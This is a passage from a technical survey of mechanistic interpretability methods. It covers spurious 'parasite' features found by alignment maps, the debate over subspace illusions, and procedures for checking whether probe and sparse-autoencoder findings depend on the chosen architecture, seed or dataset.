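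Suppose g ranges from −1.1 to −0.9 for masculine subjects and from 0.9 to 1.1 for feminine ones. All the sentences have n = −1, and the verb is reliably singular when n is below −0.5 and plural when it is above 0.5. A swap between genders changes g by at least 1.8 and must raise n by more than 1.5 to make the verb plural, so the multiplier must exceed 0.83. A swap within a gender changes g by at most 0.2 and must change n by less than 0.5 to keep the verb singular, so the multiplier must be below 2.5. The φ above uses a multiplier of 1, which satisfies both conditions.

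None of these conditions requires the two concepts to be related. However, the proof also requires the network to already follow the algorithm on ordinary inputs, which the theorem doesn't state. A model that can add meets this condition for addition, but no competent model meets it for the made-up gender rule. If both sentences are about women, the swap changes almost nothing and the verb stays "is", but the rule predicts "are". In the gender experiment, the team instead trained φ to leave the output unchanged when both subjects had the same gender.

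Rotations need stricter conditions because they have to write along the same direction that they read. In the example, the best direction is halfway between g and n, and it turns only half of the change in gender into a change in number. The swap from "woman" into "man" then stops at (0, 0), which is on the boundary. If g took the values −3 and 3 instead, the same swap would reach (0, 2) and the verb would be plural. The theorem for rotations therefore requires the groups to be far apart compared with the values of h along the steering direction. It also limits how much each group varies along both directions.

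### A rotation and four extra numbers

The experiments compare a rotation with "rotation+linear", which rotates h and then applies an invertible 2 × 2 matrix to the first two coordinates. Both methods swap a single coordinate. The matrix adds only four numbers, but they let φ read from one direction and write to another.

For the gender rule, Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 new pairs. They measured how much a swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb over the original verb, and reported the logarithm of that factor. In Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, the rotation had some effect, and rotation+linear had a stronger effect across layers.

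They repeated the test on two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.03 with a rotation and 2.83 with rotation+linear, which means that the swap multiplied the odds by about 8 and 17. In GPT-2 Medium, the scores were 2.53 and 2.46, so the rotation alone multiplied the odds by about 13. They leave open whether the rotation had found a parasite feature there. But no rule linking gender to verb number should exist in either model, so these scores are a warning about rotations too. (Multiplying the odds by 13 doesn't necessarily make the intended verb the more likely one.)

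The second experiment used a concept that a model might well have, namely whether an addition requires carrying a one. Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, the swap should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations do poorly on this variable, as the benchmark in the previous section showed, but rotation+linear reached an accuracy of at least 96.6%.

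This could mean that Llama represents the carry in a way that rotations miss. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained maps to make the carry change the answer by some other number, such as 3. The maps reached at least 96.6% accuracy again for every number from 1 to 9. Since no sensible method of addition uses the carry to add 3, those maps must have found parasite features. Sutter and colleagues infer that the map for 10 probably did too. Its high accuracy is therefore poor evidence that Llama uses the carry here. But Llama may still use it, since we would see the same results if it did and the map could also exploit other steering directions.

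### Intervention landscapes

An *intervention landscape* shows how much the output changes after moving a representation to each point in the plane formed by the two coordinates that the 2 × 2 matrix transforms. For each point, Sutter and colleagues moved the representation of a random test prompt there and recorded the change.

For both the gender rule and the carry, the two groups of original prompts differ along one diagonal of the plane, while the output changes along the other. Both groups lie in a region where the output doesn't change. For comparison, the team trained the same kind of map on genuine number agreement, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". In that map, singular and plural prompts lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, so one direction can both separate the inputs and steer the output.

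Sutter and colleagues treat the right angle between the two directions as a sign of a parasite feature. But angles in this plane are not very reliable, because the 2 × 2 matrix can stretch the plane. The positions of the groups are better evidence. In the carry landscape, we can move a prompt from the sums with a carry to the sums without one, and its answer does not change. Swapping both coordinates should therefore do almost nothing, even though swapping one changes the answer by ten. In the earlier example, too, swapping both coordinates turns "man" into "woman" and leaves the verb singular.

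### Removing the plane

If Llama's addition depended on this plane, removing the plane's contribution to h should reduce accuracy. Sutter and colleagues removed it and ran the rest of the model.

| What they removed | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The plane that φ found | 98.8% |
| A random plane (10 trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

Llama can add almost as well without the plane, but it may still normally use it. Later components can compensate for what is missing, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. Llama may also store the carry in several places, in which case removing one copy would have little effect on its addition.

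The drop of 0.3 points may not be pure noise either. If ± 0.13 is a standard deviation, the result is about two and a half standard deviations below the average for random planes. Random planes are also a weak control, since a random plane in a space with thousands of dimensions probably contains little that the model uses. Removing planes that separate the inputs as well as this one does would be a fairer test. Even if this plane is irrelevant, Llama might still represent the carry elsewhere, perhaps non-linearly.

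### The dispute over subspace illusions

Researchers had already argued about a similar problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described an "interpretability illusion" that combines two directions. The *disconnected* direction varies with the concept, but later layers don't use it. The *dormant* direction could change the output, but it hardly varies on ordinary inputs.

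Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden layer is h = (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, so h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant. Suppose we swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. The hidden layer becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, as if we had replaced h₃, which normally determines the output.

They then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small, using the task from the previous section in which a model completes a sentence with the right name. Distributed alignment search found a direction for the order of the names in an MLP layer (a block that processes each token separately), although earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the task. It also found one in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced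 the model's preference for the original name, with the share of predictions that changed in brackets. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the other name on average.

| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| All activations | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

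In the MLP layer, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthens the original preference. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the swap activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They also consider whether the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel out. But they found such directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, and think it unlikely that signals cancel in every layer where one could find an illusion.

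Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that a genuine representation will usually have a part that later layers ignore, because nothing stops earlier layers from using directions that later layers ignore. When they remove the disconnected part of h₃ in the copying network, only 20% of h₃'s effect remains, so the test rejects the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

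That figure depends on how the vector is scaled. Removing the disconnected part shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues leave it short. If we rescale it to length one, as swapping along a direction normally requires, the output reaches 5 and h₃ passes. But the illusory direction then passes too, because the two directions have the same remaining part. Either way, the test can't distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the two directions' roles.

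Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real models. They read the 4.2% as a failure to find any structure, since their own studies routinely reach much higher accuracy. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues changed facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, fitting each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction can simply memorise the source's answer.

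Parasite features avoid some of these objections. The maps reach high accuracy on the carry, and Sutter and colleagues trained them on many examples and tested them on new ones. They argue that the feature is spurious because the model processes the two directions independently. This doesn't require the discriminative direction to be disconnected, so later layers need not ignore it. They admit that independence is hard to define. It is clear enough for gender and verb number, but the carry should affect the tens digit, so the argument there relies on the landscape and the ablation.

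### When the altered state looks normal

Checking whether a swap leaves h in a state that the network could reach by itself may not single out these maps. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often fail this check. For example, if ordinary representations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The paper reports similar shifts in real models with several methods, including sparse autoencoders and a version of distributed alignment search.

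They call such a state a *divergent representation*. It is harmless if it differs from ordinary representations only in ways that later layers ignore, but pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. Whether it counts as harmless depends on the claim being made, because a change that doesn't affect the final output can still mislead someone studying an intermediate layer. As a partial remedy, they add a term to the loss that keeps altered representations close to ordinary ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of the swaps.

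*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that this work did not establish a principled way to identify harmful divergence, and that real networks have no ground truth to check against. Parasite features make this harder because they can produce states that look normal. In the first example, the swap from "woman" into "man" gave (1, 1), which is exactly how the network represents "women", but the network would never reach that state from "The man next to the counter".

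### What linearity guarantees

If swapping one coordinate of a linear φ works reliably, some weighted sum of activations must distinguish the inputs, and moving the activations along some fixed direction must change the output. Unlike an unrestricted map, a linear φ cannot act as a lookup table.

A linear alignment map can still find a spurious concept, because the single direction that a rotation uses can be a mixture of two unrelated directions, one that encodes the concept and one that changes the output. For the carry, the success of rotation+linear shows that Llama's representation distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without one, and that some direction changes the answer by ten. It remains unknown whether Llama itself uses that distinction to control the answer at that layer.

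## How can one test whether a finding depends on the concept map?

The basic test is to fit concept maps with different architectures to the same representations and see whether the finding changes. But two maps with the same architecture can also disagree, so a change counts against the finding only if it is larger than the change between two runs of the same architecture. The procedure below combines steps that researchers have mostly used separately.

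### State the claim first

A finding can be a claim about which concepts a layer contains, how strongly each concept appears in each input, which concepts matter most for the output, or what happens when someone edits them. Each kind needs its own comparison between maps, because two maps can give the same result for one kind and different results for another.

Suppose h has two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. One probe has weights (1, 5) and another has weights (1, −5). They point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.92. Their scores for how strongly each input has the concept still have a correlation of 0.995, because the second coordinate hardly varies. But if we steer the network by adding a probe's weights to h, one probe raises the second coordinate by 5 and the other lowers it by 5. If later layers use that coordinate, the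 two edits could have opposite effects.

To test a claim about which concepts are most important, one can count how many concepts two top-ten lists share. *UFO* (2023) did this for explanations of a scene classifier, varying how faithful and how easy to understand the explanations had to be. For most scenes, the lists shared only one or two concepts. The overlap expected by chance depends on the total number of concepts. With 100 concepts, two random lists of ten share one on average.

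The order of the concepts can matter too. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compares rankings of input features by *rank agreement*, the share of the top k that have the same position in both lists. The measure works equally well for concepts. "Wheels, grass, sky" and "grass, wheels, sky" contain the same concepts but have a rank agreement of 1/3.

To test a claim about interventions, one can make the same edit through each concept map, such as changing "French" to "not French", and count how often the network's outputs match.

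### Train a graded set of maps

For a labelled concept, it is reasonable to compare a linear probe, a kernel probe or one with a single hidden layer, and a deeper network. For unlabelled concepts, one might compare several sparsity rules or encoders of different depths. All the maps should use the same layer and the same training and test examples, with several seeds for each architecture. A regularised linear probe usually reaches the same solution whatever the seed, so it is better to also train each run on a different random sample of the training data.

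The maps should also be about equally accurate, since otherwise they may disagree just because one is worse. If a linear probe can't match a deeper one's accuracy, as with exclusive-or, one can compare it with a smaller or less trained version of the deeper probe, and report the best version of each separately.

Two accurate probes must also agree on many inputs. If each is 90% accurate on a yes-or-no concept, they must agree on at least 80% of inputs, and if their errors are independent they agree on 82%. An agreement of 85% is only slightly higher than independent errors would give. Correlating the two probes' scores separately for inputs with and without the concept is more informative, because the label is constant within each group and so can't produce a correlation there.

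SAEs are harder to match, since one can match the number of active latents or the reconstruction quality, but often not both. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared five types of SAE on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. Two latents count as the same if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the table, "stable" latents recur in at least 95% of other runs, and "unstable" ones in at most 5%. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents per batch, and HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work with several values of k.

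| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

With about 60 active latents, the ReLU SAE is the most stable but reconstructs worst. SAEs can instead be matched on reconstruction. JumpReLU with 93 active latents and TopK with 80 both explain 90.2% of the variance, but 60% of JumpReLU's latents are stable, compared with 50% of TopK's. Reconstruction quality can't explain this difference, although the two SAEs now differ in their number of active latents.

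These figures compare only SAEs of the same type. To find out whether concepts depend on the architecture, we would also need to know how many of a TopK SAE's latents reappear in a JumpReLU SAE.

The concept maps being compared should be trained for the same amount of time, and long enough for the unstable share of latents to level off. In the paper's main experiment, that share fell early in training for TopK latents, then levelled off and was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

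### Compare maps that have no directions in common

A linear probe has one weight vector per concept, a kernel probe has stored examples, and a deep probe has several weight matrices. We can't compare these directly, but we can run all the probes on the same inputs and compare their outputs.

The simplest comparison is the correlation between two maps' scores for a concept. If one map gives probabilities and the other gives raw scores, a rank correlation is better because it depends only on how the scores rank the inputs.

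One can also compare two concepts by their highest-scoring examples, which people usually use to name unlabelled concepts. But Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, warn that two concepts can have the same top images but unrelated scores on all the others, so they also look at images where one concept's score is much higher or lower than predicted from the other's.

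*Gradients* show how each map's score would change if h changed slightly. A linear probe has the same gradient at every input, but a deeper probe's gradient can vary. For the exclusive-or probe |a − b|, the gradient is (1, −1) at the input (1, −1) and (−1, 1) at the input (−1, 1). Averaging these gives zero, so the probe would seem to have no direction. It is better to compare the two maps' gradients at each input and then average the similarities. Coordinates that hardly vary can distort this comparison, as in the example with weights of 5 and −5, so it helps to rescale each coordinate by its standard deviation first.

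Finally, one can test whether one map's concepts predict the other's. Kondapaneni and colleagues used a version of this test on two image classifiers. They find concepts in each network, then fit a linear regression that predicts one network's concept scores from the other's activations, with a penalty that favours using few neurons. The correlation between predicted and actual scores measures how well the other network represents the concept. As a baseline, they also predict each network's concepts from its own activations.

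This method needs a change if both maps use the same frozen backbone. The activations are then identical, so a prediction from h might succeed even if the other map missed the concept. The prediction has to use the other map's concept scores instead, and the baseline can be a prediction from a second run of the first map.

The earlier example with wheels and grass shows what this can reveal. NMF found the concepts "wheels" and "grass", while PCA found "more wheels than grass" and "more of both than usual". Across the four pictures, a linear regression gives these results:

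| Predict from | "More wheels than grass" | "More of both than usual" |
|---|---|---|
| "Wheels" score | 91% of variance | 9% of variance |
| "Wheels" and "grass" scores | 100% | 100% |

The two maps contain the same information but divide it into different concepts. For SAEs, it is therefore useful to report how well one can predict a concept in one map from the other map's best single latent, its best five and all of its latents. If the best single latent is enough, both maps have found the concept. If the prediction needs hundreds of latents, the information is there, but someone inspecting that SAE one latent at a time would probably not find the concept. The prediction should also be tested in both directions, because a large set of concepts can predict a small set much better than the small set predicts the large one.

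Some differences between maps may not affect the network's output. Kondapaneni and colleagues test this by replacing one concept's scores with the predicted scores, rebuilding the activations and running the rest of the network on them. If the output stays the same, the difference had little effect on the decision.

### Separate architecture from chance

Here is an invented example. Someone trains three architectures with five seeds each, for a total of 15 maps. Each architecture gives ten pairs of maps, so there are 30 pairs within architectures. Each of the three combinations of architectures gives 25 pairs, so there are 75 between them. Suppose the mean agreement is 0.80 within architectures, 0.60 between them and 0.25 by chance. We can then define

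normalised agreement = (between − chance) / (within − chance) = (0.60 − 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.25) = 0.64.

A value of 1 means that maps with different architectures agree as well as repeated runs of one architecture, and 0 means that they agree no better than chance. The value in the example is 0.64, so changing the architecture loses about a third of the above-chance agreement found between repeated runs. This is a constructed measure with no established threshold, so the value alone doesn't show whether a finding is reliable.

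One can estimate chance agreement by shuffling the inputs for one of the two maps and repeating the comparison. If the comparison matches each latent with its best partner, the matching must also be repeated after the shuffle, because the best of thousands of unrelated latents will often look fairly similar. For two probes of the same labelled concept, a better baseline is the agreement expected if their errors were independent, which was 82% in the example above.

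The 75 pairs come from only 15 maps, so they are not independent. A permutation test accounts for this by comparing the real grouping of maps by architecture with the other possible groupings. There are 126,126 ways to divide 15 maps into three groups of five. If architecture makes no difference, the gap between within-group and between-group agreement should be about as large for the real grouping as for most of the others. With two architectures and three seeds each, there are only ten possible groupings, so the real one would show the largest gap by chance one time in ten.

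Averaging can also hide large differences in stability between architectures, like those in the table of SAEs. Suppose repeated runs of a linear probe correlate perfectly and those of a deep probe correlate at 0.60. If the deep runs differ only by independent noise, the correlation between a linear and a deep probe can't exceed √(1 × 0.60), or about 0.77, so a correlation of 0.75 would be nearly as high as possible.

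*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shows how easily one can mistake chance for an effect of architecture. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which learns several nested dictionaries at once, on Gemma-2-2B. The variants differed in their number of nested levels, and he trained each with three seeds. He then calculated how much of the variation in 34 measures of SAE quality came from the variant, the seed and the point in training. Only seven of the measures, four of them measures of reconstruction, varied clearly with the variant. For several others, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds.

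Evaluating the same SAE twice can also give different results. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one SAE and calculated that two single scores must differ by about 3.9 times the standard deviation to count as reliably different. For a test that probes for concepts with five latents, that minimum difference is 0.008. For a test that removes misleading correlations from a probe by switching off latents, it ranges from 0.031 to 0.086 across the settings he highlights.

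Chanin's variants were all quite similar, and he found that the measures agree better when SAEs are very different. He also compared how good the SAEs are rather than which concepts they contain. Two SAEs could score identically on all 34 measures and still share few latents.

### Joint training needs four models

Joint training changes h, so the directions found in a frozen backbone can't be compared with those found in a jointly trained one. The concept scores can still be compared, as long as both models receive the same inputs. To separate the effect of depth from that of joint training, one can train a linear and a deep map on a frozen backbone, and train both again with the backbone free to change. All four models should start from the same trained backbone and use the same concept labels.

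For the exclusive-or concept, the four models could reach these accuracies:

| | Frozen backbone | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 75% | 100% |
| Deep map | 100% | 100% |

Depth adds 25 percentage points when the backbone is frozen but nothing when it is trained jointly, because the backbone can then learn the missing step itself. Testing only jointly trained models would therefore suggest that the architecture doesn't matter. Five seeds for each of the four kinds of model give 20 models, which form 40 pairs of the same kind and 150 pairs of different kinds.

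Accuracy can't reveal leakage, as the example with cars and lorries showed. A test for leakage should therefore compare scores among inputs with the same concept label and check whether the main task's label explains the differences. A probe on a frozen backbone is trained without that label, so it is less likely to separate cars from lorries in this way, though it could do so by accident.

Two additions make the results easier to interpret. The first is to count how often the jointly trained network gives the same final output as the original, since its concepts can't explain the original if the two behave differently. The second is to freeze the jointly trained backbone and fit new linear and deep probes to it. If a new linear probe succeeds on that backbone but not on the original, joint training has made the concept linear.

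In Koh and colleagues' study of knee x-rays, a jointly trained bottleneck beat linear probes on an ordinary network. This comparison covers roughly the top row of the table. A deep probe on the ordinary network would show how much of the gap comes from joint training and how much from the limits of a linear probe.

### Controls for different errors

Maps with different architectures can all make the same mistake, so agreement between them is not enough to show that a finding doesn't depend on the map. The table lists some controls, the mistakes they can detect and the questions they don't answer.

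| Control | Mistake it can catch | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The probe has memorised its labels | Whether the probe computes the concept |
| Untrained network | The result doesn't depend on what the network learned | Whether a trained network uses the concept |
| Test inputs with new content | The map has memorised particular words or images | Whether the map applies a general rule of its own |
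| Ablation | The network works just as well without the supposed concept | Whether another component has compensated |
| Synthetic data with known concepts | The map misses real concepts or invents false ones | Whether real representations resemble the synthetic ones |

Several of these tests appeared earlier. Selectivity uses a version of shuffled labels. The non-linear alignment maps that worked on untrained language models did badly on unseen names. For a linear alignment map, an intervention landscape can add to the evidence from ablation.

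With synthetic data, one can test which architecture is right, as well as whether architectures disagree. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 100-dimensional representations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They trained four types of SAE with the correct number of latents and the correct average number active, then counted how many of the true directions had a close match in each SAE.

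When all the concepts were equally common, TopK SAEs found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs found almost none (BatchTopK found three of the 3,200), although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the concepts and the other three found 7–9%. Most of the concepts that each type found were among the most common.

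It is unclear whether these results apply to real models. TopK and BatchTopK performed very differently on these synthetic data but were almost identical in stability and reconstruction on GPT-2. The synthetic concepts were also independent, whereas real concepts tend to occur together. Korznikov and colleagues expect that more realistic data would only make the task harder, but it could also change how the architectures rank.

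Researchers can also use data with known concepts to check whether a benchmark is a good measure. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on a more complex synthetic dataset and checked whether those with higher benchmark scores had learned the concepts better. When the test for removing misleading correlations switched off many latents, SAEs that had learned the concepts less well tended to score higher. For SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, scores on this version of the test even fell during training.

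### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard analysis at the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper argues that probes, SAEs and even causal methods can produce equally plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. It recommends treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. Here, the alternative is that the map or the input data alone would produce the same concepts.

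In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a further control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

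A language model described each of 100 latents from each SAE, then used the description to judge which highlighted tokens had activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control scored near chance. Many reconstruction measures were also similar. The trained model had a clearer advantage at the smallest sizes. This fits earlier work in which Bricken and co-workers could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

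A random network can produce interpretable latents because it still gives the same word a similar representation each time. Latents in the randomised models responded to words such as "trainers", "papers" and "tasks", which are easy to describe. Only the trained models had many latents that responded to a range of words and still matched their descriptions. Latents also responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not of the randomised ones.

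The SAEs may therefore have described the random networks correctly, since information about words is present there. But this doesn't show that the network had learned the concept. The control is most useful when the concept isn't already visible in the input. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

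Different ways of randomising a network give different results. Models with random weights of the same size as the trained weights resembled the trained models more closely than the original untrained models did. It would be sensible to try both kinds of random model, because the one with size-matched weights is the harder test.

A 2026 follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 but also compared seeds. A large share of the SAE latents were stable across seeds on the trained model, but most were unstable on a random GPT-2. Descriptions of the random model's latents could still get high scores, so comparing seeds distinguished the two models where scoring the descriptions might not have. This result is for a single SAE architecture, and it would be useful to know whether the latents of other SAE types are also unstable on random networks.

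Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with fixed random decoder directions, with a fixed random encoder, or with "soft-frozen" decoder directions, which had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The soft-frozen version was often nearly as good as an ordinary SAE. For a BatchTopK SAE, the accuracy of descriptions was 0.88 for the soft-frozen version and 0.90 for the ordinary one. In a test of editing facts about places, the soft-frozen version did as well as the ordinary one or better.

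However, a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, and the learned part can then make up 36% of its squared length. The soft-frozen SAEs therefore learned a good deal. Fully frozen decoders did much worse on most tests. For instance, a JumpReLU SAE explained 58% of the variance with a frozen decoder, 79% with a soft-frozen one and 85% with an ordinary one.

The exception is probing for a concept with the single best latent, where a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder matched the ordinary one, with an accuracy of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, a few will track any given concept by luck. Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds should expose this problem, because if two decoders of this size were drawn uniformly at random, the closest match for a typical latent would have a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

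### Hold the dataset fixed

The data used to fit a concept map can affect the result as much as its architecture. In 2022, Ramaswamy and colleagues studied a scene classifier using a method that explains each predicted scene as a weighted sum of concepts. They applied the method with two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts for a hockey arena included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

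They also used Network Dissection to name 123 of the classifier's neurons with each collection, and 60 received very different names. One neuron was labeled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Names such as "plant" and "potted plant" counted as similar. The network and the method were the same in both cases. A likely reason is that some concepts are more common in one collection than in the other. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

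More recent work suggests that SAEs are also sensitive to their training data. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* cites a 2025 study by Cho and co-workers, who argued that the text used to train an SAE can differ in part from the text the model was trained on. They reported that SAEs agreed better across seeds when trained on text the model had written. For labelled concepts, Schröder and colleagues compared linear probes with larger ones and got different results depending on the training dataset.

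If researchers change the map and the dataset together, they can't tell which one changed the concepts. Every map should therefore have the same training data, label definitions and test data. But this makes the conclusion specific to one dataset. In the example with weights of 5 and −5, the correlation between the two probes' scores falls from 0.995 to −0.92 in a dataset where both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1. The whole comparison is therefore worth repeating on a second dataset, preferably one that resembles the network's training data, as Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend.

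### How to read the results

If different architectures agree almost as well as different seeds, the finding probably isn't specific to one architecture. But agreement can also come from a bias that all the maps share. In the earlier example, linear and deep probes may both learn to use maleness as a clue to French. Most SAEs have a linear decoder and treat each token separately, so comparing ReLU and TopK SAEs doesn't test the effect of either assumption. The maps compared should differ in the assumption most likely to have produced the finding.

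If equally accurate maps disagree, accuracy on the original data can't show which one is right. One can look for the inputs on which they disagree most, or create new inputs, such as French passages about women. A probe that relied on maleness will do badly on these. If both probes do well, interventions may show which one corresponds to something the network uses. If the question is still open, it is most accurate to report both concepts as candidates.

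When only the expressive map succeeds, the network may encode the concept non-linearly, or the map may have computed the concept itself. A good first check is to test the same map on an untrained network, because success there means the network didn't need to learn the concept. If the map fails there, one can train linear probes on later layers. A linear probe that succeeds a layer or two later suggests the network does compute the concept, though perhaps only after the layer being tested. One can also try rewording the concept, which removed the need for a non-linear probe in the Othello model.

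A larger map can also do worse than a linear one, which is usually a sign of too little data or poor training. If results vary as much between seeds as between architectures, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of architecture. In that case, a broader claim, such as that a group of latents spans the same subspace in every run, may be more stable than a claim about single latents.

No published study seems to run this whole comparison, although several come close. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses many seeds and five types of SAE but doesn't report how well the types agree with each other. Chanin separates variants from seeds but compares quality scores rather than concepts. Korznikov and colleagues compare architectures at equal reconstruction quality, but they know the true concepts only for synthetic data. For SAEs on a model like Gemma-2-2B, training time is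 probably not the main obstacle. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU, so 15 of them would take about 180 hours.
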